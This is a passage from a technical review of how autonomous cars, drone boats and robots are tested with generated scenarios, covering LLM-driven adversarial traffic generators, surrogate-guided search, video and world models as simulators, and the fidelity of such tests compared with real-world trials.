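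Mei and colleagues compared the program with random selection and two simple rules. One rule picks the vehicles with the shortest time to collision, and the other uses a "kinetic field", a formula for how much danger a moving vehicle creates around it. The figures are the shares of scenarios that ended in a collision.

| Selection method | Two attackers, car replays its recorded path | Two attackers, software drives | Five attackers, software drives |
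|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.0% | 26.9% | 36.9% |
| Shortest time to collision | 76.3% | 45.4% | 54.0% |
| Kinetic field | 83.1% | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| LLM-attacker | 90.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

The results in the first column are the most impressive but the least informative, because a car that replays its recorded path cannot brake or swerve. A collision shows only that the generator can hit a target whose path is fixed. The same applies to the attack rates in the KG-ASG table, where KG-ASG succeeded in 92.6 per cent of scenarios against a replayed car but in only 39.0 per cent against driving software that could react. LLM-attacker's lead over the better simple rule also shrinks to 5.4 percentage points when driving software controls the car, and disappears with five attackers.

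Writing and refining the program took an average of 4.4 hours, about half of it spent on simulation. The system can then generate a scenario with two attackers in about a quarter of a second.

In a second 2025 paper, *Seeking to Collide*, the language model also chooses the attacker's behaviour. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025) give a DeepSeek model a recorded scene and ask for the most dangerous behaviour open to a nearby vehicle, such as cutting in or braking hard. Code that a language model wrote earlier turns that behaviour into a path for the vehicle. DeepSeek-R1 chose the same behaviour as the researchers in 81.5 per cent of 81 scenes.

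The R1 version caused collisions in 75 per cent of the scenes, compared with 41 per cent for a model that predicts traffic movements and 22 per cent for a language model limited to two behaviours. The 22 per cent figure mostly shows that two behaviours are too few, and a programmer could also have written a longer list. The system also added a behaviour that was not on its list, a "Blind-Side High-Speed Merge" during a double left turn. The first version of the code for this behaviour missed the car, so a language model revised it until the attacker merged into the car's path and hit it. Mei and colleagues do not report how many of their collisions a good driver could have avoided.

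### Search with a surrogate

A surrogate is a model that predicts a test's result with less computation than running the test. For the drone boat, engineers could train a small neural network on thousands of encounters involving an older version of the navigation software. The network would estimate the chance of failure in each new encounter, and the engineers would mostly run those with high estimates.

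Predictions based on the old version may be wrong for the new one. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, call this the surrogate-to-real gap:

*g(s) = f\*(s) − f(s)*,

where *f\*(s)* is the real chance of failure from situation *s* and *f(s)* is the surrogate's prediction. If the surrogate predicts a 60 per cent chance of failure and the new software fails 10 per cent of the time, the gap is minus 50 percentage points. "Real" here refers to the actual system under test, which may itself exist only in a simulator.

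Their method, IRTest, contains no language model. It mostly tests situations that the surrogate predicts are dangerous, but a fixed share of its tests use ordinary situations in case the surrogate has missed a danger. After every 5,000 tests, it retrains the surrogate on the results. The table shows how predictions changed over 150,000 tests when 5 per cent of the tests used ordinary situations.

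| Task | Flagged situations that really fail | Failing situations that the surrogate flags |
|---|---|---|
| Three predators catching prey | 5.8% → 31.5% | 55.5% → 14.4% |
| Three agents reaching landmarks | 13.7% → 71.5% | 36.8% → 43.5% |
| Two-legged walker | 17.2% → 45.1% | 41.1% → 15.8% |

Testing became much more productive, but in two of the tasks the surrogate model ended up flagging a much smaller share of the dangerous cases. It apparently concentrated on the types of failure it detected most reliably. Testing ordinary situations would reveal the remaining failures, but only with enough tests.

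When fewer tests can be run, Yang and colleagues combine three surrogates and adjust the weight of each. This worked well with 10,000 tests, but one of the surrogates was trained on the system under test. Engineers testing a new system would not have such a surrogate.

### What "more failures" can mean

A higher failure count could mean that a method causes failures more often, finds more kinds of failure, or finds failures that matter in the real world. Each of these claims requires different evidence, but researchers often treat a higher count as proof of a better test.

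Even a simple collision count can favour different methods depending on whether it is taken per scenario or per simulated hour. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), from the University of Michigan-Dearborn, compares a pair of language models with PAFOT, a genetic search that repeatedly alters and recombines its best scenarios. The language models caused a collision in 90.8 per cent of their scenarios, against 79.1 per cent for PAFOT. But PAFOT averaged more collisions per simulated hour, 179 against 136, although its results varied more.

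It is harder to show that a method finds more kinds of failure. In the aircraft task, LLMTester nearly tripled the number of failures without adding any distinct states. In the two car tasks and the cooperation task, the number of distinct states rose roughly in proportion to the number of failures. Even then, many distinct states may result from the same fault, as may the violations in the Text2Scenario tests. Engineers could count faults more directly by repairing one and rerunning every failure. For example, if 120 of 150 failures disappear after the repair, those 120 had the same cause.

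A collision matters as a test failure only if the car could have avoided it. Ghazal and colleagues count a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the two seconds before it, the car had five metres of free space to one side or enough clear road to stop. By this rough measure, 60 per cent of the collisions their system produced were avoidable, the highest share among the methods they compared. The share was 40 per cent under one speed setting and 80 per cent under the other, so a raw collision count can greatly overstate the number of failures that matter.

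LLM-attacker provides better evidence, because Mei and colleagues also used its scenarios for training, which reduced crashes in ordinary traffic. Driving software trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 22.6 per cent of ordinary recorded scenes that were not in its training data. Adding scenarios with two attackers chosen by LLM-attacker cut this to 8.8 per cent, while attackers chosen by the kinetic field cut it only to 19.5 per cent. However, software that crashes in nearly 9 per cent of ordinary scenes still drives poorly, and a commercial system may already have overcome the same weaknesses. Estimating how often any of these failures would happen on real roads also requires realistic probabilities for the scenarios.

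### What the language model adds

A language model might contribute knowledge of unusual events that ordinary search lacks, but the blind-side merge is only one example. KG-ASG's language model, which picks the collision type and the attackers, needed 1,500 training examples based partly on established accident categories. Much of its useful knowledge therefore came from people who had already studied crashes.

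There is better evidence that language models reduce the number of simulator runs. LLMTester found 1.5 to 3.7 times as many failures as MDPFuzz in the same number of tests. Part of this gain came from the small random changes rather than the language model, since LLMTester found fewer failures without them. It seems to work well to have the language model make large changes and an ordinary program make small ones.

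Reducing the number of runs is most valuable when each run is slow or expensive, as with a detailed simulator or a real boat in the loop. In a fast simulator, the language model can become the bottleneck. At five seconds per call, the 150,000 tests in the IRTest experiments would need nearly nine days of calls, made one after another. Ordinary search is enough when a scenario has few parameters. For the aircraft task, a grid with ten values per parameter would need only 10,000 tests, about three times as many as LLMTester ran.

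None of these experiments compares a language model with a well-adapted surrogate on the same system and with the same number of runs. Such a comparison should be fairly easy to arrange, because the LLMTester and IRTest papers share five authors and both use the walker and the landmark task. The language models in the Chinese experiments are now old, and newer ones may be better at the fine adjustments that GPT-4o-mini handled badly.

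### Drones, ships and groups of agents

The aircraft task is the closest of these experiments to a drone test because the system under test, a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, is meant to keep uncrewed aircraft from colliding. But the simulation is two-dimensional, and the intruder flies straight ahead at constant speed whatever the other aircraft does. The results show that the loop can find dangerous starting positions, but they do not show whether it can control an intruder that reacts.

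The predator and landmark tasks involve the kind of cooperation a group of drones would need, but their agents are simple shapes on a small map, with no radio failures, wind or sensor errors. A language model could suggest such problems, but the simulator would need to represent them before a search could use them.

The ship collision search described in the first section uses an ordinary algorithm, and adding a language model would not remove the need for constraints. In the drone boat's fog encounter, a search that only maximised collisions would soon converge on the lowest visibility, 50 metres, which leaves less than five seconds between first sight and impact. Testers would need a model of an expert helmsman to identify which encounters a boat of that size could escape.

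In military tests, the likelihood constraint is the hardest to set, because a limit based on the enemy's usual tactics could exclude surprising attacks. Testers could instead require only that an attack be physically possible and that a good defender could survive it, but they might then spend much of their effort on attacks that no enemy would attempt.

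## Video and world models as virtual test environments

The generators in the previous two sections produce positions and movements, and a conventional simulator then renders the scene. This is a weakness when the system under test turns camera images directly into a planned path, because the system may react to the simulator's artificial look as well as to the traffic. Video models can render more natural scenes. Engineers can use them to alter a recorded drive, generate clips for testing perception, or run a closed-loop test in which the model renders new frames after every action the car takes.

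### Altering a recorded drive

If a car brakes correctly for a truck on a dry afternoon, engineers can use a video model to test whether it would also brake at night. They keep the recorded positions of the road and vehicles and have the model redraw the drive in the dark. *X-World* (2026), from the car maker XPeng, shows this with written descriptions that change sunset to night, sun to rain or China to Germany. The model generates every frame and keeps none of the original footage.

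Engineers can also add something to the scene. In one XPeng recording, the car drives straight past a black car. XPeng's engineers added a cyclist who darts out from behind the black car, and the driving software stopped the car in time. This example doesn't show how reliably the software stops.

An object added to a scene has to match the surrounding light. *Apollo World* (2026), a system from the technology company Baidu, uses a model trained on 600 ten-second scenes to correct mismatches. The training examples showed objects put back into their own scenes with the wrong colour or lighting, and the model learned to restore the original footage.

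As in the artificiofactual experiments, redrawing a scene changes more than the one thing under test, so engineers need a redrawn daytime version as a control. If the software brakes in 95 per cent of the original drives, 85 per cent of the redrawn daytime drives and 80 per cent of the redrawn night drives, darkness accounts for only 5 points of the 15-point drop, and the redrawing accounts for the other 10.

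Edits can also damage the scene, for example by bending a straight road. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a European study that edits simulator images rather than recordings, uses an automatic check for this. A model marks the road in the original and edited images, and a program discards the edit if the two road shapes differ too much. Between 52 and 99 per cent of the edited images were valid, depending on the method. The best method repainted everything except the road.

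In 108 simulations, the edits exposed 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions did. This is good evidence that new surroundings reveal weaknesses. However, Baresi and colleagues leave out changes in friction, so cars grip a snowy road as if it were dry.

Video models also have the least training data for bad weather. Rain, fog and snow made up only about 6.3 per cent of the training data for *ZYT-World* (2026), a driving simulator with seven cameras, even though rare conditions were deliberately kept when the data was thinned out.

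### Clips that come with the answers

Testers would have had to label the objects in Sora's clips afterwards. Driving models usually start from a layout, with a box for each vehicle and lines for the lanes, and generate images to fit it, so the correct labels exist before the video is made.

DriveDreamer, from 2023, was an early Chinese system of this kind. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) places it among the early diffusion models for driving scenes. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) lists DriveDreamer's clips as eight frames long, from six cameras. Such systems mainly produced extra training data, according to *DriveArena* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a closed-loop simulator developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Newer models such as *HelloWorld* (2026) still take maps and boxes as explicit inputs.

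The labels are correct only if the model draws what the layout specifies. Yang and colleagues checked this on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. They regenerated its 150 validation scenes from the original layouts, then ran UniAD, a camera-based driving system, on the real and generated images. UniAD's main detection score was 49.85 out of 100 on the real images and 30.03 on the generated ones.

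The model may have left out or misplaced some vehicles, and it may have drawn others in ways that UniAD could not recognise. The score does not separate these causes. In either case, a detector that fails on such a clip may work well on a real road.

Checking before and after generation can remove some bad clips. Xiaomi's developers used 10,000 recorded clips as starting points for videos of rare hazards. They checked each written prompt for consistency, including whether it left enough distance to brake, and repaired those that failed. They then watched the videos and removed the poor ones. They used the remaining videos for training, but testing would require at least as much care.

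### The closed-loop cycle

DriveArena shows most clearly how a generated world can respond to a car:

1. A traffic simulator places the car under test and the other vehicles on a map, which can come from the free online service OpenStreetMap.
2. A program projects the lane lines and a box around each vehicle into the view of every camera.
3. An image model draws all the camera views to fit these outlines. It also receives a text description, the camera positions and the previous images, which help it keep the same style.
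4. The driving system receives the new images and plans a path for the next three seconds.
5. The traffic simulator moves the car along the first part of that path, moves the other vehicles in response and checks for collisions. The cycle then starts again.

The cycle repeats every half second of simulated time, so a two-minute route takes 240 rounds. The traffic simulator always has the exact position of every vehicle, so an ordinary program can serve as the oracle. A badly drawn truck may cause a collision, but the program will still detect it.

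At each step, the system receives

*step score = C × D × A*,

where *C* is the score for avoiding collisions, *D* is the score for staying on the drivable area, and *A* is a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. For a closed-loop run, Yang and colleagues average the step scores and multiply the result by the share of the route completed. The run ends early if the car hits something or leaves the road.

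#### UniAD's scores in real and generated scenes

Yang and colleagues first let UniAD plan paths without controlling the car, which makes this an open-loop test.

| Images and traffic | UniAD's average score |
|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.910 |
| The same drives with generated images | 0.902 |
| New simulated roads and traffic, with generated images | 0.636 |

The first two scores are almost equal, but this is weak evidence that the images are realistic enough for testing. On the same regenerated drives, UniAD's detection score fell by 40 per cent. Yang and colleagues attribute the small difference between the first two scores partly to UniAD's strong dependence on information about the car's own motion. A system that plans mostly from its current speed and direction can score well even when the images are poor.

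The third score is much lower, but the roads, traffic and images all differ from the original recordings, so the images' effect on the score is unknown. When UniAD controlled the car on four routes, it completed an average of 13.7 per cent of each and usually failed at the first turn. Its final score was 0.086. Yang and colleagues call these results preliminary. Running the same routes with a conventional renderer would help separate UniAD's faults from the image model's.

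### Why consistency is difficult

When a truck overtakes the car, it leaves one camera's view as it enters the next. Its shape, colour and position must match in both. Small errors matter because driving software can use two cameras to judge distance. For a distant object,

*distance ≈ b / θ*,

where *b* is the gap between the cameras and *θ* is the angle between their lines of sight to the object, in radians. With cameras half a metre apart and a truck 30 metres away, *θ* is about 0.95 degrees. If one image misplaces the truck by a tenth of a degree, the estimated distance can change to 33.5 metres.

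*X-World 1.6* (2026), the successor to XPeng's first model, measures this kind of error. A program draws a line from each camera through the centre of the same object and calculates how far apart the lines pass. The average gap was 18.4 centimetres in the first version and 16.9 in the best overall variant of the new one. A small gap means that the camera views are consistent with each other, but they could still show the object in the wrong position.

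Using different lenses makes the task harder because a straight kerb may look curved in one view and straight in another. ZYT-World combines four fisheye cameras, each covering more than 180 degrees, with three ordinary ones. Its developers therefore give the model the viewing direction for each part of each image so that it can relate the views to one another.

Errors also build up over time because the model uses its own earlier frames as input. At ten frames a second, if the model moves the vehicle ahead an extra 10 centimetres forward from one frame to the next, the vehicle will appear to travel one metre per second too fast. In Xiaomi's nuScenes tests with six cameras, an image-quality score (lower is better) worsened from 19.62 for clips of 21 frames to 58.90 for clips of 211 frames.

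A model that keeps only the most recent frames in memory may draw a different building when the car returns to the same street. The traffic simulator stores the vehicles' positions but not the look of the surroundings. XPeng's developers report that their newer model can run for more than 30 seconds but may not correctly restore scenery that has been hidden for a long time.

#### The cost of responding quickly

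An ordinary video model refines all the frames of a clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. This is impossible in a closed loop, where later frames depend on actions the car has not yet taken. Developers therefore use the ordinary model to train a faster one that relies only on earlier frames. They also train the faster model on its own output so that it learns to handle its earlier mistakes.

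ZYT-World's slow model generates video in 40 rounds of refinement, and its fastest version does so in one. The fastest version keeps about 95 per cent of the slow model's score on two standard measures of similarity to real video. For testing, a detector's results on the generated video must also match its results on the real video, and that agreement fell from 0.712 to 0.581 out of 1. A developer who checked only picture similarity would miss much of the loss that matters for testing.

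### Systems from car makers and robotaxi operators

By late 2026, Chinese companies were connecting these models to the driving software they sell or operate. The table compares their systems with DriveArena and ZYT-World.

| System | Training data | Main inputs | Length or speed | Comparison with real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveArena | 700 nuScenes scenes | Layout, text, camera positions, earlier images | No fixed length | UniAD's scores above |
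| *X-World* | Ten-second recordings from seven cameras | Car's motion, other road users, lanes, text | 24 seconds | Examples only |
| *X-World 1.6* | Twice as much as the first version | The same, plus traffic lights, road markings and recorded scenery | Over 30 seconds | Improvement over the first version only |
| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* | Fleet recordings, public data, simulated and generated hazards | Layout, reconstructed scenery, car's motion | 45 seconds from seven cameras | Ranking of six software versions |
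| *Apollo World* | 55,000 half-minute scenes from ten cameras and four lidars | Layout or reconstructed scenery, text | Whole trips | Selected runs, without scores |
| *ZYT-World* | Millions of 81-frame clips from seven cameras | Car's motion, layout, camera geometry | Four frames a second on two processors | Image and detector measures only |

Xiaomi's comparison is the most useful for testers. The company ran six versions of its driving software in the generated world and compared the results with road tests. It reports that the rankings matched for two behaviours, dangerous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a high figure is good on one scale and bad on the other.

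With only six versions, the usual 95 per cent intervals are wide, running from about 0.24 to 0.99 for the strength of the first correlation and from about 0.09 to 0.98 for the second. The two behaviours are also given as examples, so it is unclear how well the others matched. The result supports using the simulator to choose which version to try next on the road, but not treating its failure rate as the failure rate in traffic.

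XPeng's developers compare the path their software plans from generated video with the path it plans from the corresponding real video. The average gap between the ends of the two paths was 20.9 per cent smaller with the new version than with the first. The developers publish only this change, so outsiders can't tell how large the remaining gap is. *WorldLens* (2025), a set of tests for driving world models, includes a similar measure.

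They also tested whether the simulator reproduces known failures. Reviewers judged the new version better than the first in 19 per cent of cases, similar in 77.4 per cent and worse in 3.6 per cent. "Similar" includes cases where both versions reproduced the failure badly, and the developers warn that these figures are not a success rate.

Image generation speed limits how many tests a company can run. With 12 simulations sharing four processors, the new XPeng model averages 8.94 seconds to produce one set of images from all seven cameras. At the first version's 12 frames a second, a 30-second scenario would take about 54 minutes. Because the 12 simulations run in parallel, this is practical for overnight testing but slow for a search that needs thousands of consecutive runs.

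#### Who controls the other traffic

Baidu connected its generated world to the software that drives its Apollo Go robotaxis. The other road users are learned models that have their own destinations and react to the robotaxi. In one run, a rider emerges in front of the car, the car brakes, and the rider backs away.

Baidu's engineers can make the other drivers in the simulation more cautious or more aggressive. In a test on crowded scenes, the car under test had a collision in 2.1 per cent of cases with the most cautious setting, 3.8 per cent with the default and 15.6 per cent with the most aggressive. A collision rate from a simulation like this is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how the other drivers behave.

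A program also checks each predicted movement for collisions and for vehicles leaving the road. If a movement fails, a conventional planner looks for a safer one. Like the parser described earlier that slows speeding cars, this step could remove reckless driving that the tester wants, but engineers can turn the planner off.

### Generation and reconstruction

Engineers can also rebuild a real place from recordings instead of having a model generate it. A common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a large number of soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and opacity until images of the blobs match the recorded ones. The colour of a pixel is

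*colour = Σ cᵢ × aᵢ × (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − aᵢ₋₁)*,

where *cᵢ* is the colour of blob *i* along the line of sight, counting from the front, and *aᵢ* is its opacity there. If the front blob has an opacity of 0.75 and the next 0.8, the first supplies 75 per cent of the colour and the second 20 per cent.

Many arrangements of blobs can produce the same image from the recorded position but very different images from a position to one side. The reconstruction is therefore less reliable away from the recorded path. XPeng's developers found that reconstructions reproduced recorded drives accurately but could not handle large lane changes or routes unlike the original. *M4World* (2026) likewise contrasts the accurate structure of reconstruction with the greater variety of generation.

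The usual accuracy test does not reveal this weakness. Of seven methods tested on ten nuScenes drives, Baidu's produced the images closest to the recorded frames. But the developers built each scene from every other frame and tested it on the frames in between, which lie on the same path.

Several companies now combine the two approaches. Baidu renders a reconstructed scene, then uses a video model to repair the image. On scenes with visible defects or inserted objects, the repair improved the image-quality measure used above from 78.3 to 24.7 (lower is better). XPeng's developers rendered reconstructions along alternative routes and trained their model to recover the real video recorded on the original route, making about a million such training pairs.

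The combination still has to generate whatever the recording missed. Suppose a car moves into the right-hand lane, bringing into view a side street that was hidden in the original drive. The software may brake if the model draws a van there but not if it draws an empty street, whereas a tester on the real street would know which was correct.

Engineers could at least record which parts of an image are based on measurements. One version of XPeng's model already receives a map of the areas without measurements so that it can fill them in. If testers kept that map, they could separate failures involving recorded scenery from those involving generated scenery.

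For now, reconstruction is the better choice for checking whether a software update fixes a known failure at a known junction, if the car stays near its original path. Generation is more useful when the car may take a different route or drive somewhere new. Baidu shows complete virtual trips from a hotel near Hong Kong's airport to four destinations, and proposes using such trips to reduce road testing before the service expands. Its examples do not include matching real trips, which would be the obvious way to test that proposal.

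### Sensors other than cameras

A generated world for testing a car with lidar must include distances as well as images. Baidu's model represents each lidar scan as a grid in which every cell holds the distance to the nearest surface, the strength of the returning pulse and whether a pulse returned. The model generates the lidar and camera data together from the same layout, and exchanges information between sensors whose views overlap.

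This lets weather affect both kinds of sensor. When the developers changed a scene to heavy rain, the road became shiny in the camera images and returned fewer lidar pulses, because a wet road reflects the beam away from the sensor. The trucks and signs stayed in the same places.

On 200 scenes kept out of training, the fast model's generated lidar points differed from the real ones by 0.333 metres on the paper's distance measure, and the slower model's differed by 0.275 metres. An error of that size may not matter for a truck 50 metres away, but it could affect whether a car appears to fit through a narrow gap.

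Simulating infrared and radar would require information that ordinary video does not contain. In the drone boat's encounter in fog, a thermal camera might detect the fishing vessel's warm engine housing before an ordinary camera detected the hull. Colour video does not record temperature, so a model trained only on such video would have to estimate it without measurements. Radar measures closing speed, and the strength of its return signal depends on the hull's material and shape.

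Baidu's approach suggests that developers could add these sensors by keeping one shared description of the scene and training the model on synchronised recordings from each sensor. Some of this data exists for roads, since about half the clips in one public dataset that Xiaomi used include radar. A boat developer would need similar recordings at sea, and the scene description would have to include the waves, because they hide other vessels and tilt every sensor on board.

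## Whether generated tests represent the real world

A generated encounter is a good guide to what would happen at sea or on the road only if the vessels or cars move as real ones do and the people steering them make realistic choices, however convincing its camera, lidar and radar data are. Even when each encounter is realistic, a set of them gives a badly wrong failure rate if dangerous events are far more common in it than in reality.

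### Four kinds of fidelity

Fidelity therefore has four parts.

| Kind | What has to match reality |
|---|---|
| Appearance | What the sensors record |
| Physics | How things move, stop and collide |
| Behaviour | What the other people, vessels or vehicles choose to do |
| Frequency | How often each kind of situation occurs |

A generated scenario can be realistic in one respect but not another. Suppose a video model generates the drone boat's encounter with a fishing vessel in fog. The vessel looks real but stops within its own length, which is physically wrong. Engineers replace the video with a good simulation of hulls and waves. The vessel now moves properly but holds its course until impact, when most skippers would sound a horn and turn. The engineers then model the skipper on real ones, which makes each encounter believable. But near misses are still far too frequent, because they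 make up half the test set and happen in only one in a thousand real crossings of the harbour.

Hu and colleagues' survey lists lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users as differences between virtual and real driving. These cover the first three rows of the table. Researchers often treat frequency separately. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) mentions that some researchers also use "reality gap" for the likelihood of a scenario, but leaves that question out of its study.

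According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), the gap between simulation and the real world can affect both individual test verdicts and judgements about whether a set of tests is adequate. Unrealistic appearance, physics or behaviour in the simulation can turn a pass into a failure or the reverse. Even if every verdict is correct, the set as a whole can be misleading if scenarios occur at unrealistic frequencies.

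Errors in simulated behaviour often make a test too easy. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) points out that simulated traffic tends to lack jaywalkers and erratic drivers because programmers find them hard to reproduce with rules.

### Whether video models follow physical laws

The best-known early test came from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Technion in Israel. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models from scratch on simple two-dimensional simulations, such as a ball rolling at constant speed or two balls colliding. They gave each model the first three frames, let it generate the rest and compared the balls' speeds in the generated video with the correct speeds.

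When a rolling ball's size and speed were within the range of the training data, the average speed error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measurement alone. Outside that range, it was 0.427. Larger models and a hundred times as much training data did not reliably reduce this out-of-range error.

The models seemed to copy the closest training example instead of applying a rule. After training on fast balls that rolled in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball reverse for no reason. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a blue square. This is worrying for tests of rare hazards. A model that has seen few drifting trawlers might turn one into an ordinary trawler under way, making the test easier without anyone noticing.

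Kang and colleagues also had more encouraging results. When the training data left out a middle range of speeds, the models got most of the missing speeds right if the range was narrow, but drifted towards the faster or slower speeds they had seen if it was wide. Increasing the number of object combinations in training from 6 to 60 cut the share of physically implausible videos of new combinations from 67 to 10 per cent. These were small models of simple shapes, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

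Later benchmarks test full-scale models. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical rules it obeys, including that solid objects do not pass through each other and that nothing floats. This catches gross errors, but simulation tests often depend on quantities such as stopping distance. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road and nearly 100 on ice, yet a video in which it stops on ice in 14 metres could earn all five points.

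In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten video models for everyday scenes, such as a book sliding into a can, with specified gravity, friction and starting speed. They then worked out which values would explain the motion in each video. The rank correlation between the requested and the measured gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. When they asked MiniMax-H3, a Chinese model, for the Moon's gravity of 1.62 metres per second squared, the motion matched 11.8, more than the Earth's. At that gravity, an object dropped from one metre would land after 0.4 seconds instead of 1.1.

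The same experiment shows why picture quality is a poor guide to whether the physics is right. A "video" that repeated the first frame beat all ten models on three standard measures of visual similarity. Li and colleagues also tested pairs of scenes in which a change of speed or another condition reverses the outcome, such as whether the can tips over. The best model got both outcomes right in 42.1 per cent of the cases the team could judge. A tester looking for the speed at which a car can no longer stop in time would need much better results.

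Suitable training can help a great deal. At the Harbin Institute of Technology, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, adapted six video models using 5,206 clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Before this training, none of the models could make the lamp swing normally. Afterwards, five of them reproduced even a subtle effect, which is that wide swings take longer than narrow ones:

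*T ≈ T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)*,

where *T₀* is the time for a very small swing and *θ* is the largest angle, in radians. A swing of 60 degrees takes about 7 per cent longer than one of 10 degrees. Nobody had given the models this equation.

In another Harbin test, the shaking changed halfway through a clip while everything before it stayed the same. The best model, Wan, produced the right change in motion in 60 of 63 cases. This is close to the control needed for artificiofactual experiments, which change one cause and keep the rest of the world the same. However, the experiments used a plain black background and usually a single object, and the models learned brief impacts, which collision tests depend on, less well than continuous motion.

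The combined evidence suggests that a video model can learn the physics of a narrow task from good examples, but that testers should not assume it gets the physics right in other tasks. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models do worse when several physical laws act in sequence, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. Both conditions apply to a skid that ends in a collision on a real road.

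### The same system in simulation and in reality

The most direct way to check fidelity is to run the same system in simulation and in the real world. Lambertenghi and colleagues did this with a small car on indoor tracks, a conventional simulator and two kinds of driving software. They also tried mixed reality, which adds virtual objects to the real car's sensor data as it drives. In the easier conditions, the car succeeded under every method. The table shows the share of runs that failed in the conditions where the results differed.

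| Software and course | Simulation | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar-based, same course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera-based, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator therefore produced false alarms for one system and missed real failures in both. When the researchers gave the lidar-based software the exact positions of the obstacles, it succeeded in every run, both simulated and real, so the simulator had failed to reveal the software's perception errors. The samples are small and the car is a scale model, but the results support the idea behind parallel testing, that mixing real and virtual elements can make a test more realistic.

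*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for generated worlds, running robot-arm software in seven world models and in a conventional simulator that served as the reference. Across five versions of the software, the best world model's success rates correlated with the reference at 0.597, but the stage of the task at which the robot failed correlated at only 0.052. Repeating the reference runs gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, so chance explains little of the gap. An engineer relying on the generated failures could easily repair the wrong part of the software.

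The world models also made the software look less sensitive to its surroundings than it was. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut the reference success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Only two of the seven models predicted any drop, and both predicted one of 20 percentage points. The models understated the change in 95.2 per cent of 420 such comparisons. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues chose changes with large effects, and no model can overstate a fall from 100 per cent to zero.

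Six of the models were also compared with a real humanoid robot. The model that best reproduced where the robot failed at sweeping up rubbish had a correlation of 0.47 on that task, but only 0.05 on collecting clothes. A good match on one task is therefore weak evidence of a good match on another.

Other robotics researchers have found that a simulation can rank systems correctly but still get their success rates wrong. In *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically, three control programs stacked dishes successfully in 100, 100 and 40 per cent of real attempts but in 64, 34 and 0 per cent of simulated ones, although the correlation between real and simulated rates was 0.883. The scenes that *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs from real ones gave correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but the simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Errors can be much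 larger on individual tasks. In *X2Real* (2026), a program succeeded at one task 70 per cent of the time in reality and never in simulation, although the overall correlation was 0.74.

As with Xiaomi's driving software, virtual worlds like these can help engineers choose between versions, but engineers cannot use them to predict how often each version will fail.

Generated video also seems to work best close to its training data. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between results in its simulator and on a real robot for four tasks, using starting positions from the simulator's training distribution. In the more varied scenes of *PolaRiS* (2025), an open-source video model often generated false events when the robot touched objects, which made its results hard to score.

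### What a validity check can catch

Testers can filter out some bad scenes automatically. Baresi and colleagues, who use diffusion models to redraw the surroundings of a simulated road, asked people to judge their filter. The judges agreed on 87 pairs of images. The filter had accepted 51 of these, including 3 in which the road had changed shape, and rejected 36, including 16 that were fine. The published error rate of 3 per cent is a share of all 87 pairs, and the rate among those the filter accepted was about 6 per cent.

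The filter checks only the shape of the road, so an image can pass it and still look artificial, which may have affected the results. Of the 600 failures in the main experiment, 411 came from the method whose images people rated as the least realistic, so a tester who picked the method with the most failures would have picked that one. The researchers suggest that the odd appearance may have misled the driving software. They also point out that these images differed most from the software's training data, which would make them harder even if they looked real. Nobody can tell how many of the failures were genuine without trying them on a real car.

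### Correcting for frequency

Even if appearance, physics and behaviour are all perfect, scenarios may be more or less common in the generator than in reality. Testers can correct for this with the weights *p(x)/q(x)* from the discussion of Sora, which divide a scenario's probability in reality by its probability in the generator. This works only if testers know *p(x)* and if *q(x)* is above zero wherever failures occur.

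An invented example shows how large the correction can be.

| Type of event | Share of reality | Share of generated set | Failure rate | Weight, *p/q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 0.01% | 1.998 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 0.002 |

The system fails about 5 per cent of the generated tests but only about 0.02 per cent of real encounters. Half of those real failures happen in ordinary encounters and half in rare ones. Treating the test failure rate as the real one would make the system seem about 250 times as dangerous as it is.

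The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a single set of tests can still be misleading. Among 10,000 generated tests, about 500 rare ones fail, which is enough to estimate the failure rate in rare scenarios well. The 5,000 ordinary tests produce half a failure on average. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of them fail, which gives an estimated overall failure rate of about 0.01 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that exactly one fails, which raises the estimate to about 0.03 per cent. Testers who want a failure rate therefore also need many ordinary scenarios, which generative models are not usually used to produce.

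#### Events that the generator never produces

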